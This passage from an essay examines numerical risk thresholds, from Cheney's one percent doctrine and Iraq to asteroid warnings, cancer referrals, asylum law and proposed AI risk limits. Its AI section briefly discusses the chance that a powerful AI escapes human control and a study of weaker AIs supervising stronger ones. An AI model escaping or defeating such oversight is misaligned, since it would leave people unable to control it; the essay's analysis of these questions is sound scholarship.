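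Whether Cheney's condition was true depends on what counts as help. If advice counts, the scientists probably did help al-Qaeda develop a weapon, and the chance was never as low as 1 percent. But their help almost certainly didn't bring a bomb within reach, because uranium was a larger obstacle than knowledge. Bergen points out that all known thefts of highly enriched uranium between 1993 and 2006 totaled less than 8 kilograms, and the simplest bomb needs 25.

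The difference between getting scientific help and getting a bomb also affects the arithmetic. Suppose that scientific help would have given al-Qaeda a 1 in 20 chance of getting a working bomb. A 1 percent chance of such help then adds only a 1 in 2,000 chance that al-Qaeda gets one. Someone who takes the 1 percent as the chance of a nuclear explosion leaves out the hardest step, which is turning that help into a working bomb.

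### A threshold with no estimate behind it

Cheney's remark was a conditional threshold statement. He said what should follow if the chance was 1 percent, without saying that it was. He does not seem to have taken the figure from an intelligence estimate. The assessments that the commission describes used words rather than numbers, calling al-Qaeda "unlikely" to have built a nuclear device or obtained enough fissile material, and "significantly less likely" to have acquired a complete weapon. In a November 2001 report, the CIA saw a real possibility that the group would develop a crude device. Cheney had already called the event a low-probability one, and "1 percent" put a number on that description.

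Cheney contrasted the 1 percent standard with "preponderance of evidence", the standard of proof in American civil trials, where a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not. He was replacing a standard of just over 50 percent with one of 1 percent. The aim was to stop officials from waiting for proof, so half a percent or 2 percent would have served as well. In ABC News' *Cheney's One Percent Doctrine*, the mathematician John Allen Paulos quotes Suskind's comment on the word "evidence": "the bar was set so low that the word itself almost didn't apply".

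A low threshold can be reasonable. Paulos adds that the probability that justifies an action is sometimes even less than 1 percent. The threshold depends on the effort and risk the action involves, and some of the early steps against UTN involved very little of either. Pakistan questioned the scientists, and Bush asked the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, "point blank" whether Russia could account for all its nuclear material, as The Washington Times (2007) reports from Tenet's memoir. A chance far below 1 percent would have justified that question. But Cheney didn't tie his threshold to any particular action, so it could justify a telephone call or a war. By asking for the response that a certainty would deserve, he also removed the usual reason for choosing the less drastic action, which is that the threat is unlikely.

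Suskind thought the doctrine was new mainly because it separated analysis from action, which American foreign policy had largely kept together. Some separation is sensible, since people buy fire insurance without believing their house will burn down, and a president can guard against a plot that analysts think is probably imaginary. But applying the doctrine still requires analysis to decide which threats reach 1 percent, so Cheney's statement that "It's not about our analysis" can't be right even on his own terms.

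Analysts would rarely be able to show that the probability of a threat is below 1 percent. Suppose they think there is a 10 percent chance that a group has a secret weapons programme, and their search would find a real programme nine times out of ten and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the probability falls to about 1.1 percent, so they still have to treat the programme as a certainty. Searches inside al-Qaeda were much worse. The commission found that analysts had no hard data when they concluded that bin Laden had no nuclear device, and that they had little confidence in their judgments because of "substantial" gaps in what they knew. With such weak evidence, almost any serious suspicion stays above 1 percent.

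An enemy can also exploit a 1 percent threshold, since a claim made in an interview can be enough to trigger a full response. On 8 November 2001, bin Laden told the Pakistani journalist Hamid Mir that al-Qaeda already had nuclear and chemical weapons "as deterrent". Al-Zawahiri said afterwards that 30 million dollars would buy suitcase bombs from a disgruntled Russian scientist. Bergen dismisses these claims as psychological warfare, but the commission records that they increased the intelligence agencies' concern.

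### The link to Iraq

According to Suskind, Cheney had set a standard that would "frame events and responses from the administration for years to come". The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 is the most important test of this claim.

Some of the evidence fits it well. Stern and Wiener (2006) argue in *Precaution Against Terrorism* that the Bush administration adopted the precautionary principle for national security after September 11. Their evidence comes from public statements and documents, so it doesn't depend on Suskind's reconstruction of a private briefing. The National Security Strategy of September 2002 called for action against threats "before they are fully formed", even if the time and place of an attack were uncertain. Bush said that the country could not wait for "the final proof", because it might be a mushroom cloud.

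The administration also shifted the burden of proof. During the 1990s, the United States and the UN Security Council had to find evidence of Iraqi weapons before they could authorise further measures. By late 2002, the White House said that Saddam Hussein had to prove he had none. Stern and Wiener point out that this would have been hard, because disclosing some weapons would have raised suspicions that he was hiding more, and denying he had any would have led critics to accuse him of stonewalling. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, later complained that the Bush administration took "unaccounted for" to mean "existing". One would expect roughly this reasoning from a government that treated small chances as certainties.

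But the administration did not defend the war by saying that a small chance was enough. In the sentence about the mushroom cloud, Bush claimed to have "clear evidence of peril". An interview with Tenet on Michigan Public (2007) includes a recording of Cheney saying, "we believe he has, in fact, reconstituted nuclear weapons". Tenet replied that the CIA thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme but didn't expect it to have a weapon until 2007 or 2009. Cheney told the public he believed Iraq had nuclear weapons, whereas someone openly applying the one percent doctrine would have said that Iraq probably had none but that the remaining chance was intolerable.

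The intelligence agencies also did not treat Iraq's weapons as a 1 percent possibility. The New York Review of Books notes that the CIA made its claims about them with "high confidence", and Tenet insists in his memoir that his agency believed those claims. The WMD Commission concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgments about Iraq's suspected weapons, as the Arms Control Association reported. If officials sincerely accepted those judgments, they did not need a doctrine about small chances, because they thought the danger was probable. In that case, the estimates were at fault, and a higher threshold for action might not have stopped the war.

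The doctrine could still have influenced decisions in private. *Tenet Spills Some Secrets* (Thomas, 2007) reports Tenet's claim that there was never a "serious debate" about the Iraqi threat. Officials who had decided that analysis matters less than response would have had little reason to hold one, but the same is true of officials who had settled on war for some other reason. Stern and Wiener mention several possible motives, including spreading democracy, deterring other hostile states and controlling oil. The public record shows that the government reasoned in a precautionary way about Iraq, but it doesn't show that a 1 percent rule led to the invasion.

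The doctrine's selective use is another reason for doubt. Greenwald (2006) argues that the main problem was less the doctrine than its "entirely arbitrary and haphazard" application. The treatment of Pakistan supports him. Pakistan already had nuclear weapons, and Pakistani scientists had met bin Laden, so on Cheney's rule it had a stronger claim to a full response than Iraq did. Instead, the United States gave it about 100 million dollars to help secure its arsenal. Stern and Wiener observe that the administration did not attack Iran or North Korea either. There may have been good reasons for treating these countries differently, such as the danger of fighting a nuclear power, but those reasons concern the downsides of acting and the chance of success, which a rule about probability alone leaves out. Since so many countries exceeded the doctrine's threshold, it can't explain why the United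 States invaded Iraq in particular.

### Missed threats and false alarms

Stern and Wiener write that counterterrorism officials can err by ignoring a real threat (a false negative) or by responding to one that isn't there (a false positive), and that measures that reduce false negatives generally increase false positives. The one percent doctrine accounts only for false negatives. After the search for Iraqi weapons ended in January 2005 without finding any, Stern and Wiener concluded that the invasion rested on a serious false positive. They concede that the risk may have looked worrying enough beforehand to justify precaution, even though the decision turned out badly.

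Their remedy is to examine what they call the full portfolio of risks, meaning those a measure would increase as well as those it would reduce. The White House already reviewed the costs and benefits of major health and environmental regulations, and they proposed a similar review for counterterrorism. They also discuss a proposal by John Yoo, a former Justice Department lawyer, for deciding when a country may attack in self-defence. Yoo would weigh the probability and consequences of an attack with weapons of mass destruction against the costs of preventing it and the chance that prevention works. His test is almost the formula for the action threshold. It could allow a preventive attack long before the enemy strikes, but unlike Cheney's rule, it could also forbid one.

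Other critics say the doctrine wastes resources. Cato Institute's *Terrible Ifs* applies Sunstein's criticism of the precautionary principle to defence, and argues that a government with limited resources can't deal with one danger in isolation. If one-percent thinking also takes up time that analysts could spend working out how probable threats are, as the Soufan Center's *The Value of an Analytic Imagination* argues, then it worsens the ignorance that made the doctrine seem necessary.

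Yet the Soufan Center also sees a strong argument for prevention when terrorists might get nuclear weapons. People who worked on the problem after September 11 make that argument best. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who led the US government's effort to find out what weapons al-Qaeda had, warns against confusing a lack of information with a lack of threat. He points out in *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* that analysts who applied the usual standards to the September 11 plot might well have concluded that it would never happen. Officials who wait for proof of a nuclear plot may not get it before the attack.

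The commission's findings on biological weapons support this defence. Before the invasion of Afghanistan, US agencies thought that al-Qaeda had "probably" acquired a small amount of a dangerous agent, which the public version of the report calls Agent X. Investigators then discovered an organised programme with several sites, commercial equipment and specially trained staff, which had been running for two years before September 11. One counterterrorism official told the commission that his colleagues had "just missed it". The agencies had underestimated this hidden weapons programme at about the same time as they began to overestimate another. Harmouch (2026) goes further, arguing that al-Qaeda might have acquired a workable nuclear device if the United States had not destroyed its Afghan sanctuary and secured Pakistan's help.

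But the invasion that exposed these programmes began on 7 October 2001, before Cheney stated his doctrine. It was a response to an attack that had already killed thousands of people, so justifying it did not require treating a 1 percent chance as a certainty. The Afghan case shows that acting without complete information can be worthwhile, but not that analysis should matter less. The commission concluded that analysis should matter more, and wanted better human intelligence, clearly stated assumptions and routine methods of "quantifying uncertainty". Mowatt-Larssen separates the terrorist threat from the intelligence failure over Iraq. He thinks the evidence about al-Qaeda was much better, so his defence also relies on analysis.

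Defenders of early action also have trouble verifying their case. In June 2003, the US government warned of a high probability that al-Qaeda would attack with weapons of mass destruction within two years. No such attack came. Mowatt-Larssen asks whether the intelligence was wrong, whether somebody exaggerated it for political purposes or whether counterterrorism had neutralised the threat. Precautions taken after a warning can prevent the predicted attack, so the absence of an attack doesn't settle which explanation is right. It also isn't evidence that the precautions worked, unless investigators can find the plot that was stopped.

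### Borrowing the doctrine for climate policy

Soon after Suskind's book appeared, Sunstein noticed that Cheney's reasoning resembled an argument Cheney's political opponents were making. In a blog post that Daily Kos (2009) quotes, Sunstein wrote that the precautionary principle favours an aggressive response to improbable disasters, "such as climate change". He said that another vice president, Al Gore, could be understood as applying the principle to the climate, and added that Gore believed the chance of disaster was well over 1 percent.

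The *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman made the comparison famous in a December 2009 column, reprinted in the Cayman Compass as *Going Cheney on climate* (2009). He wrote that he buys insurance when a problem is irreversible, potentially catastrophic and has "even a 1 percent probability of occurring". Like Gore in Sunstein's account, he thought catastrophic warming was much more likely than that, at least if the world carried on as before. Friedman therefore gave a rough forecast as well as a threshold, while Cheney had given only the threshold. A reader who disputed the forecast could still accept the rest of the argument if they put the chance at 1 percent or more.

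Friedman's comparison to insurance also made the doctrine more moderate, perhaps without his meaning it to. Insurance costs more when a loss is more likely, so the comparison supports some spending on a small chance of disaster and more as the chance rises, whereas Cheney's rule does not adjust the response to the probability.

The argument became looser as others repeated it. Climate Shifts' *The precautionary principle and climate change* (2009), a blog post that welcomed Friedman's column, summarised it as saying that we need to act if there is a 1 percent chance that man-made warming "is real". Friedman's figure was about a problem that could become catastrophic, whereas the blog's was about whether the problem exists at all. The post also says it doesn't really matter whether the warming is real, because cutting emissions and developing alternative energy have many other benefits. A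 reader could easily conclude that even campaigners think man-made warming is unlikely. Any low threshold carries this risk, because readers can mistake the minimum evidence needed to justify action for the evidence available.

The shared logic did not bring the two political camps together. Friedman complained that many defenders of Cheney's doctrine on nuclear terrorism told everyone not to worry about the climate. Lambert (2009), in *Climate Change and the Non-Sensical Precautionary Principle*, answered him by attacking the precautionary principle itself. Stern and Wiener had found the same inconsistency in government. Bush cited the "incomplete state of scientific knowledge" in opposing the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on cutting greenhouse gas emissions, and his official in charge of regulatory policy compared the precautionary principle to a unicorn. European Greens who wanted precaution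 about food and the environment asked for firm evidence before an attack on Iraq.

Some of this inconsistency is defensible, because the two policies have different costs and chances of success. But Stern and Wiener also attribute the shift toward precaution against terrorism partly to psychology, including dread of terrorism and how easily people could imagine another attack after September 11. Americans had just watched the World Trade Center fall, whereas most of the damage from climate change was still to come.

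## Written rules that set a numerical threshold

Some institutions have written rules that set a numerical threshold in advance and state what must happen when a risk exceeds it. A separate calculation determines whether a given risk does, so people can argue about the threshold without arguing about the estimate, or the other way round. Cheney, by contrast, named no particular response that his 1 percent would trigger and had no estimate to compare it with.

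### Asteroids and the 1 percent warning

The page About IAWN traces the International Asteroid Warning Network, a worldwide collaboration of astronomers, to a UN recommendation. The same recommendation produced the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), through which space agencies would plan a mission against a threatening asteroid. SMPAG accepted the three rules in *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* in Vienna on 1 February 2017, almost eight years before anyone discovered an asteroid that would trigger a formal warning.

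| Response | Chance of impact | Size of asteroid | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a warning | Over 1 percent | Over 10 metres | Any |
| Start emergency planning on the ground | Over 10 percent | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |
| Start planning a space mission | Over 1 percent | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |

The planning group called 1 percent a compromise between being "overly alarmist" and warning too late, and thought that individuals and governments could understand the figure. It also thought an alert would show that the network was functioning. Ground planning waits for 10 percent because astronomers can then work out which strip of the Earth's surface is in danger. Mission planning starts at 1 percent because several decades of warning would leave time to send a probe to study the asteroid first.

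Nobody seems to have derived these numbers from costs and losses. If they had, the warning threshold would fall as the asteroid got bigger, because a bigger asteroid does more harm but a warning costs about the same. The actual rule requires an impact probability above 1 percent for both a 10-metre asteroid and a 10-kilometre one. The group wanted thresholds that were "simple and easy to understand", so it didn't vary the 1 percent with size.

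The first test was asteroid 2024 YR4, which a telescope in Chile reported on 27 December 2024. It was probably between 40 and 90 metres across, large enough to cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres away, and it would come close to the Earth on 22 December 2032. Centres at NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA), and a third called NEODyS, independently calculated the chance of an impact. When the figure was about 0.5 percent and rising, they compared results. They accepted minor differences but agreed that "1% should be crossed at the same time" (IAWN, 2025). All three centres' figures passed 1 percent on 27 January 2025.

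That agreement is the only point at which the threshold could have influenced the estimate. It affected when the result became official, and a suspicious reader might wonder whether it also affected the result. But a biased calculation would have been hard to hide, because the centres were working from observations that astronomers around the world had sent to a shared clearing house.

Two days later the network notified the UN, which it had never had to do before. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) gave the chance of an impact as 1.3 percent and the chance of a safe passage as almost 99 percent. It also forecast that by April the estimate could reach "a couple tens of percent" but would more likely fall back below 1 percent.

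An estimated impact probability often rises before it falls sharply. Astronomers don't know an asteroid's orbit exactly, so they simulate many orbits that fit the observations and calculate the share that hit the Earth. New observations narrow the range of possible positions. While the Earth is still inside that range, it takes up a larger share of the range, so the probability rises. If a later observation puts the Earth outside the range, the probability drops almost to zero.

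The estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth peaked on 18 February 2025 at 3.1 percent, or at 2.8 percent in a separate assessment reported in ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*. The next day, observations from the Very Large Telescope halved ESA's figure. By 21 February the chance was below 1 percent, and three days later IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put it at 0.004 percent.

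The all-clear doesn't mean that the warning was a mistake. A sound estimate of 1.3 percent should end in a miss about 99 times in 100, and the chance that it ever climbs to 10 percent is at most 13 percent. If it reached 10 percent more often than that, and a tenth of those cases ended in an impact, the overall impact rate would exceed 1.3 percent. So a modest rise followed by a collapse was an ordinary outcome. Something similar happened in 2004, when there was no such rule, with Apophis, an asteroid about 375 metres across. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) reports that the impact probability for Apophis reached almost 3 percent.

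The warning also led to very little action, by design. IAWN's (2025) minutes from 4 February show that the planning group had met a few days earlier and agreed that it was too early for immediate action. The asteroid might not have met the 50-metre condition for mission planning anyway. IAWN decided to notify the UN again if the chance rose above 10 percent, if it fell below 1 percent, or if it was still above 1 percent when the asteroid faded from view in about April. At a 1.3 percent chance, the asteroid rule called only for a letter and more telescope time, while Cheney's rule would have called for the same response as a certain impact.

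When 2024 YR4 no longer threatened the Earth, it still had some chance of hitting the Moon, which the rule did not cover. According to IAWN's *Summary* (2026), the network's steering committee concluded in February 2026 that impacts beyond the Earth do not require formal alerts, although a threat to people there might justify a higher level of notice. IAWN also reports that new observations had reduced the chance of a lunar impact to zero by 5 March.

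### A 3 percent risk of cancer

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises family doctors in England on which symptoms call for urgent investigation. Its guideline *Suspected cancer* (NG12, 2015) uses a threshold of 3 percent for adults. If at least about 3 in 100 patients with a symptom turn out to have a particular cancer, the symptom generally justifies an urgent referral, which in 2015 meant an appointment within two weeks. The same threshold applies to urgent brain scans and endoscopies that family doctors order directly.

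The group that developed the guideline had inherited recommendations with no consistent standard. For bowel cancer, the earlier guidance covered both diarrhoea, which carried a risk below 1 percent, and iron-deficiency anaemia in men, which carried a risk above 10 percent. Few of the old recommendations corresponded to a risk below 5 percent. The group wanted a lower threshold so that more patients would be diagnosed early, but this would also expose more people to anxiety and the side effects of tests. It found no strong economic study to settle the matter, and agreed on 3 percent, which it thought would not overwhelm clinics or greatly increase the harm from unnecessary investigation. NICE later described the approach as consensus-based and pragmatic.

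With a lower threshold, doctors refer more people for each cancer they find. For a symptom with a risk of exactly 3 percent, they refer about 33 people per cancer, compared with 20 for a symptom with a risk of 5 percent. An urgent appointment therefore doesn't mean that a patient probably has cancer, and NICE asks doctors to reassure patients, where appropriate, that most people they refer do not have it.

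Although the group had no formula for its threshold, its exceptions mostly go in the direction that the formula for the action threshold predicts:

- It recommended action at risks well below 3 percent for children and young people, because curing them saves more years of life. (It set no explicit figure.)
- It allowed lower risks for simple tests such as chest X-rays and blood tests, which family doctors can arrange themselves and which help to refine the estimate.
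- It considered a different threshold for the deadliest cancers but rejected the idea. For many of them, there was no evidence that finding the disease earlier would help.

Keeping the threshold at 3 percent for the deadliest cancers also fits the formula, in which a greater harm lowers the threshold only if acting can prevent some of that harm.

Researchers produce the estimates that are compared with the threshold by following patients who report a symptom and recording how many have cancer. The estimates still depend on the choice of reference class, because the same cough may indicate different risks in different people. The group looked for risk factors that changed the predictive value of symptoms and found that only age and, for lung cancer, smoking clearly did. It also included asbestos exposure, without direct evidence from family practice, because exposure greatly raises the risk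 of mesothelioma.

A symptom such as fatigue may be a weak sign of many cancers without reaching 3 percent for any of them. The group therefore added up each symptom's risks across cancers and re-examined those whose total was 2 percent or more. It used 2 percent rather than 3 because no study had measured some combinations of symptom and cancer, so it expected the totals to be too low. This is a sensible way to handle missing evidence, because it gave more doubtful cases a second review without changing the threshold for action.

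The group turned its threshold into a list of symptoms and ages, so a family doctor can check a patient against the list during an appointment without calculating anything. The doctor can also depart from the list, because the recommendations do not override clinical judgement. The group pointed to research suggesting that a doctor's feeling that "something is wrong" has diagnostic value. That feeling is also an estimate, but other people can't easily check it.

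### A 10 percent chance of persecution

Asylum judges have to apply a threshold to a risk of persecution that nobody can estimate by counting cases. The applicant in the U.S. Supreme Court case *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987) was a 38-year-old Nicaraguan woman whose brother had been tortured and imprisoned for his political activities. She feared that the Sandinista government would interrogate and torture her too if she returned. Under American law, the government had to withhold deportation if persecution was "more likely than not", and it could grant asylum if she had a "well-founded fear" of persecution. The immigration judge had applied the first standard to both claims and rejected them.

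The Supreme Court decided, by six votes to three, that asylum has a lower threshold. The government thought it odd that asylum, which brings greater benefits, should be easier to qualify for. The Court replied that meeting the lower standard only makes an applicant eligible, and the Attorney General may still refuse. The Attorney General has no such discretion when an applicant meets the higher standard.

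Justice John Paul Stevens explained the difference in his opinion with an example from a legal scholar, who imagined a country where every tenth adult man is killed or sent to a remote labour camp. Anyone who escaped would obviously have a well-founded fear of going back. Stevens later added that an applicant with only a 10 percent chance of being shot, tortured or otherwise persecuted could still have such a fear.

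This shows that a 10 percent chance can be enough, without setting 10 percent as the minimum. *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca: The Decision and Its Implications* notes that the Court did not settle the definition of a well-founded fear. Later courts still began to use the 10 percent example as a working standard. In *Al-Harbi v. INS* (2001), for instance, the federal appeals court for the western states held that even a 10 percent chance of persecution may establish a well-founded fear. The figure had entered the law as an example of a chance well below 50 percent, much as Cheney's 1 percent stood for a case well below the usual standard of proof.

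Judges have no data comparable to the telescope data or the cancer studies. They hear the applicant's testimony, read reports about the country and decide whether the fear is reasonable. A judge who puts the chance of persecution at about 10 percent may have estimated it first, or may have decided that the applicant deserves protection and then chosen a number to match the precedent. An appeal court can review the evidence and the reasoning, but it can't check the percentage. A written threshold therefore constrains the estimate less here, though it still prevents a judge from rejecting someone merely because persecution is unlikely.

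### Compton's three in a million

The most famous numerical limit on a risk to all humanity may never have existed. In 1942, physicists working on the atomic bomb worried that its heat might set off a fusion reaction in the air or oceans and destroy the planet. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, for *The American Weekly* in 1959. By her account, he had resolved to stop if the chance of disaster proved to be more than about three in a million, but the calculated chance was slightly less, so the work continued.

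There are good reasons to doubt this. Compton's own account, in his 1956 memoir *Atomic Quest*, gives no probability. In it, the bomb was not to be built without a firm and reliable conclusion that it could not ignite the air or the sea. A 1946 technical report on the question by the physicists Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller contains no probability either. They compared the energy that fusion in the air would release with the energy that would escape as radiation, and found that the losses would always be greater. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the original calculations, insisted in 1976 that igniting the atmosphere was impossible and had never been a matter of probabilities.

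Perhaps Buck misunderstood, or perhaps Compton was trying to convey to a novelist how small the danger had seemed. In the second case, "three in a million" would mean "negligible", and a different tiny number would have served. Konopinski and his colleagues ended their report by calling for further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental foundation, but they did not express their doubt as a percentage.

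If Buck's account is right, Compton's rule still had a weakness that the asteroid rule avoids. His limit and the estimate were almost the same number, and outsiders could examine neither at the time. When an estimate falls just under a limit, people should ask which was set first. The limit was also less strict than it sounds. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all means an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, even without counting future generations.

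### Proposed limits for AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has suggested requiring AI developers to show that their systems' chance of causing human extinction is below a limit on the order of one in 100 million per year. He reasons from nuclear power, where a common target is to keep the chance of a serious accident at a plant to around one in a million per year. His limit for AI is stricter because human extinction would be far worse.

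Russell's limit is lenient on AI if judged by expected deaths, because it is only a hundred times stricter than the nuclear limit, and extinction would kill vastly more than a hundred times as many people as a meltdown. Even so, the probabilities people state for AI catastrophe are far above Russell's limit. A steady risk that adds up to 10 percent over a century is about 0.1 percent per year, which is 100,000 times the limit. A risk of 1 percent over a century is 10,000 times the limit. Ann and Ben disagree about which of these probabilities is right, but they would have to agree that AI fails the test.

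Showing that a system passes would be much harder. Even 100 million years without a catastrophe would not be enough experience to establish such a low rate. Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of rare accidents by working out how often each pump, valve and backup fails and combining the results. Nobody can yet break down an advanced AI system in that way, so Russell's limit would in practice ban such systems until someone understands them well enough to assess them, a consequence he might well accept.

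Russell proposed a threshold, whereas the physicist Max Tegmark has asked AI companies for the estimate. In May 2025 he urged them to calculate the "Compton constant", his term for the probability that an extremely powerful AI escapes human control. He told *The Guardian* that companies had to calculate the percentage and that feeling good about their systems wasn't enough. The newspaper gave Compton's own figure as one in three million, a ninth of the one Buck reported. Few readers would have noticed, since they would take either number to mean that the physicists thought the risk was tiny.

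Tegmark had attempted this with Joshua Engels, David Baek and Subhash Kantamneni in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They studied games in which a weaker AI tries to supervise a stronger one, and used the results to model how often supervision would succeed. With the stronger AI 400 points ahead on the Elo scale, which also ranks chess players, the success rate ranged from about 9 percent in one game to 52 percent in another. Other researchers can repeat these games and dispute the scores, but the final probability depends heavily on their own judgment of how well a game represents the supervision of a real system.

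In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung distinguish a risk threshold, which limits the probability and severity of harm, from a capability threshold, which names something an AI system can do that would make it too dangerous without further safeguards. A risk threshold might state that a system must not raise the chance of a cyberattack of a certain size by more than a set number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled, since harm is what people ultimately care about, but think risk estimates are too unreliable for these thresholds to govern decisions directly. They therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They also think regulators, rather than companies, should eventually decide how much risk is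 acceptable.

NICE's guideline similarly sets an acceptable risk and translates it into a list of symptoms that doctors can observe. This was possible because studies had counted how many patients with each symptom had cancer. Nobody has a comparable count for AI systems that can, say, help a novice make a biological weapon, so estimating the probability of catastrophe from a capability is still guesswork.

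The main AI laws set numerical thresholds, but none sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than 1 billion dollars of damage from a single incident. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", which the law doesn't define as a percentage. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. That figure is easy to check, but it measures the size of the training run rather than the danger. The code of practice that accompanies the Act calls for companies to define their own tiers of risk in terms of capabilities and allows them to add estimates of risk.

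Company frameworks mostly follow the same approach. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets "High" and "Critical" capability levels, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels". xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 does include numerical limits. One of its criteria for releasing a model is that the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 requests for restricted information, such as help with biological weapons. An outsider with access to the model and the test questions could check whether it meets that limit. But xAI did not state how likely a catastrophe would be if a model answered 1 request in 20, so someone who accepts the test result can still think the remaining risk is far too high.

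## Experiments on how people read and use low probabilities

When no written rule sets the response to a 10 percent risk, listeners have to infer it from how the speaker describes the risk. Psychologists have run experiments on this since the 1980s. Most concern words such as "possible" and "unlikely", but some concern low numbers and bear directly on whether "10 percent" can mean "this could happen" or "this is serious enough to act on".

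### Pointing toward an event or away from it

Any uncertain forecast that an event will happen also implies a chance that it won't. In *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, a lecture about his career, the psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen (2025) gives the example of a 20 percent chance of a new pandemic within ten years, which sounds alarming but also implies an 80 percent chance of no pandemic. Speakers who use words instead of numbers choose which possibility to stress. "A chance" and "a possibility" draw attention to the event happening, while "doubtful" and "not certain" draw attention to its not happening. Teigen named this property directionality.

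Teigen used two imaginary oil forecasters to show that a phrase's directionality is separate from how high a probability it conveys. One says it is possible that the price will reach 20 dollars in October, and the other says it is not quite certain. Two thirds of one group of participants thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. Another group learned that the price did reach 20 dollars, and two thirds of them said the first forecaster was more right. A proper scoring rule would have favored the second, because it rewards whoever gave the higher probability to what happened. Someone who warns of "a chance" of disaster can therefore expect to get credit if the disaster comes, however low the probability they had in mind.

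Researchers usually test directionality by having people finish a sentence. Given "It is possible that she will win the match, because ...", people write that she is a strong player. Given "It is uncertain that she will win, because ...", they write about her opponent. Almost everyone agrees on the direction of most expressions, but a few expressions for low probabilities are mixed. In "a small probability", for example, the noun points toward the event and the adjective points away from it.

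Numerical probabilities are more ambiguous than verbal ones. In *Ambiguous Probabilities*, Teigen and Wibecke Brun (2000) had people complete sentences such as "The team has a 30 percent chance of success, because ...". People gave more reasons for success as the percentage rose, but even at 30 percent they gave reasons for success as often as not, although failure was more than twice as probable. When the outcome was unwanted, most of the reasons were for why it would happen at even lower percentages.

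This supports the idea that a low number can work as a possibility marker, especially in a warning. It doesn't show that people ignored the size of the number, because someone who takes 30 percent as an exact estimate may still want to explain why the chance is as high as 30 percent rather than zero. Some of the effect may also come from the word "chance", which draws attention to the event happening whatever the number is. The same would be true of "a 10 percent chance of catastrophe".

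Direction also affects the advice people give. *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions* (Teigen and Brun, 1999) reports an experiment in which participants read about a patient considering a new and controversial migraine treatment. Nearly all of those who read that there was "some possibility" it would help would have advised her to try it, compared with only a third of those who read that this was "quite uncertain". Both phrases suggest a probability of about 30 to 35 percent. Another group read a number instead, and 58 percent of them recommended the treatment.

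The participants in the third group seem to have judged for themselves whether the stated odds were good enough, and they disagreed. This split is a problem for the threshold reading. If people normally took a stated number to mean "high enough to act on", the number should have worked about as well as "some possibility". Someone who wants to say "act on this" would do better to use words than a number.

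Later research on financial forecasts had broadly similar results. In four experiments with between 201 and 696 participants, people read a hypothetical expert's forecast in words or numbers. At low probabilities, they drew more pessimistic conclusions from words such as "unlikely" than from equivalent numbers such as "25 percent". They also inferred different recommendations from the two formats, which helped to explain their decisions. So people do look for advice in a forecast, and a low number discourages them less than the usual low-probability words do.

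### What "can" happen

People who explain why something is risky seldom mention how probable the harm is. Teigen describes a study in which participants discussed the risks of activities such as mountain climbing and drinking alcohol. They always mentioned how bad the consequences were, but they mentioned probability or frequency in fewer than 10 to 15 percent of cases. Instead, they said that you "can" fall and be killed, or that alcohol "can" ruin your health.

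"Can" is compatible with any probability above zero, and it doesn't appear on the lists that translate probability words into numbers. If people naturally use "can" to talk about danger, a researcher may be turning it into a number for the first time when an interviewer presses for a percentage. The number might be a real estimate, or it might mean only that the catastrophe is possible. We can't tell which from Teigen's study, because its participants could leave numbers out.

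Teigen also described to students a lottery with 1,000 tickets, ten prizes of 100 dollars and a top prize of 1,000 dollars. When asked to complete the sentence "In this lottery, it is possible to win ...", 80 percent wrote 1,000 dollars, although a 100-dollar prize was ten times as likely. The students then completed "In this lottery, it is almost impossible to win ...", and again wrote 1,000 dollars.

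In *Verbal Probabilities*, Teigen, Juanchich and Filkukova told participants that a sample of laptop batteries had lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, then asked what duration was certain and what duration was possible. Participants associated "certain" with low values and "possible" with high values that few batteries reached. Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013), in *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, repeated the task with batteries, a diet and shrinking jeans. Between 73 and 77 percent of participants named the maximum as possible, and most of them added "up to".

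Only about 5 percent of the batteries lasted 3.5 hours. When the same researchers asked students to translate "it is possible that the battery will last 3 hours" into a probability, the average answer was 53 percent. A listener who interprets "possible" that way would overestimate the chance of a maximum outcome about tenfold. Human extinction is also an extreme outcome, so people would probably call it "possible" whether they thought its probability was 30 percent or 0.3 percent.

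Whether people call an outcome likely also depends on where it falls in the range of possible outcomes. In an experiment on forecasts of a highway's cost, 79 percent of participants called a narrow band in the middle of the range likely, though it had only a 16 percent chance of containing the final cost. Few called the highest costs likely, though these also had a 16 percent chance. Teigen explains that people call an outcome likely when it is typical. By that standard, a catastrophe with a 16 percent chance could strike most people as unlikely because it would be so unusual.

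In another of the 2013 experiments, participants chose among categories such as car colours, some much rarer than others. About one in ten chose the rarest category as "possible", but one in four chose it as "entirely possible". Juanchich and colleagues speculate that the more emphatic phrase suits conversations where someone wants to make sure a rare outcome isn't overlooked.

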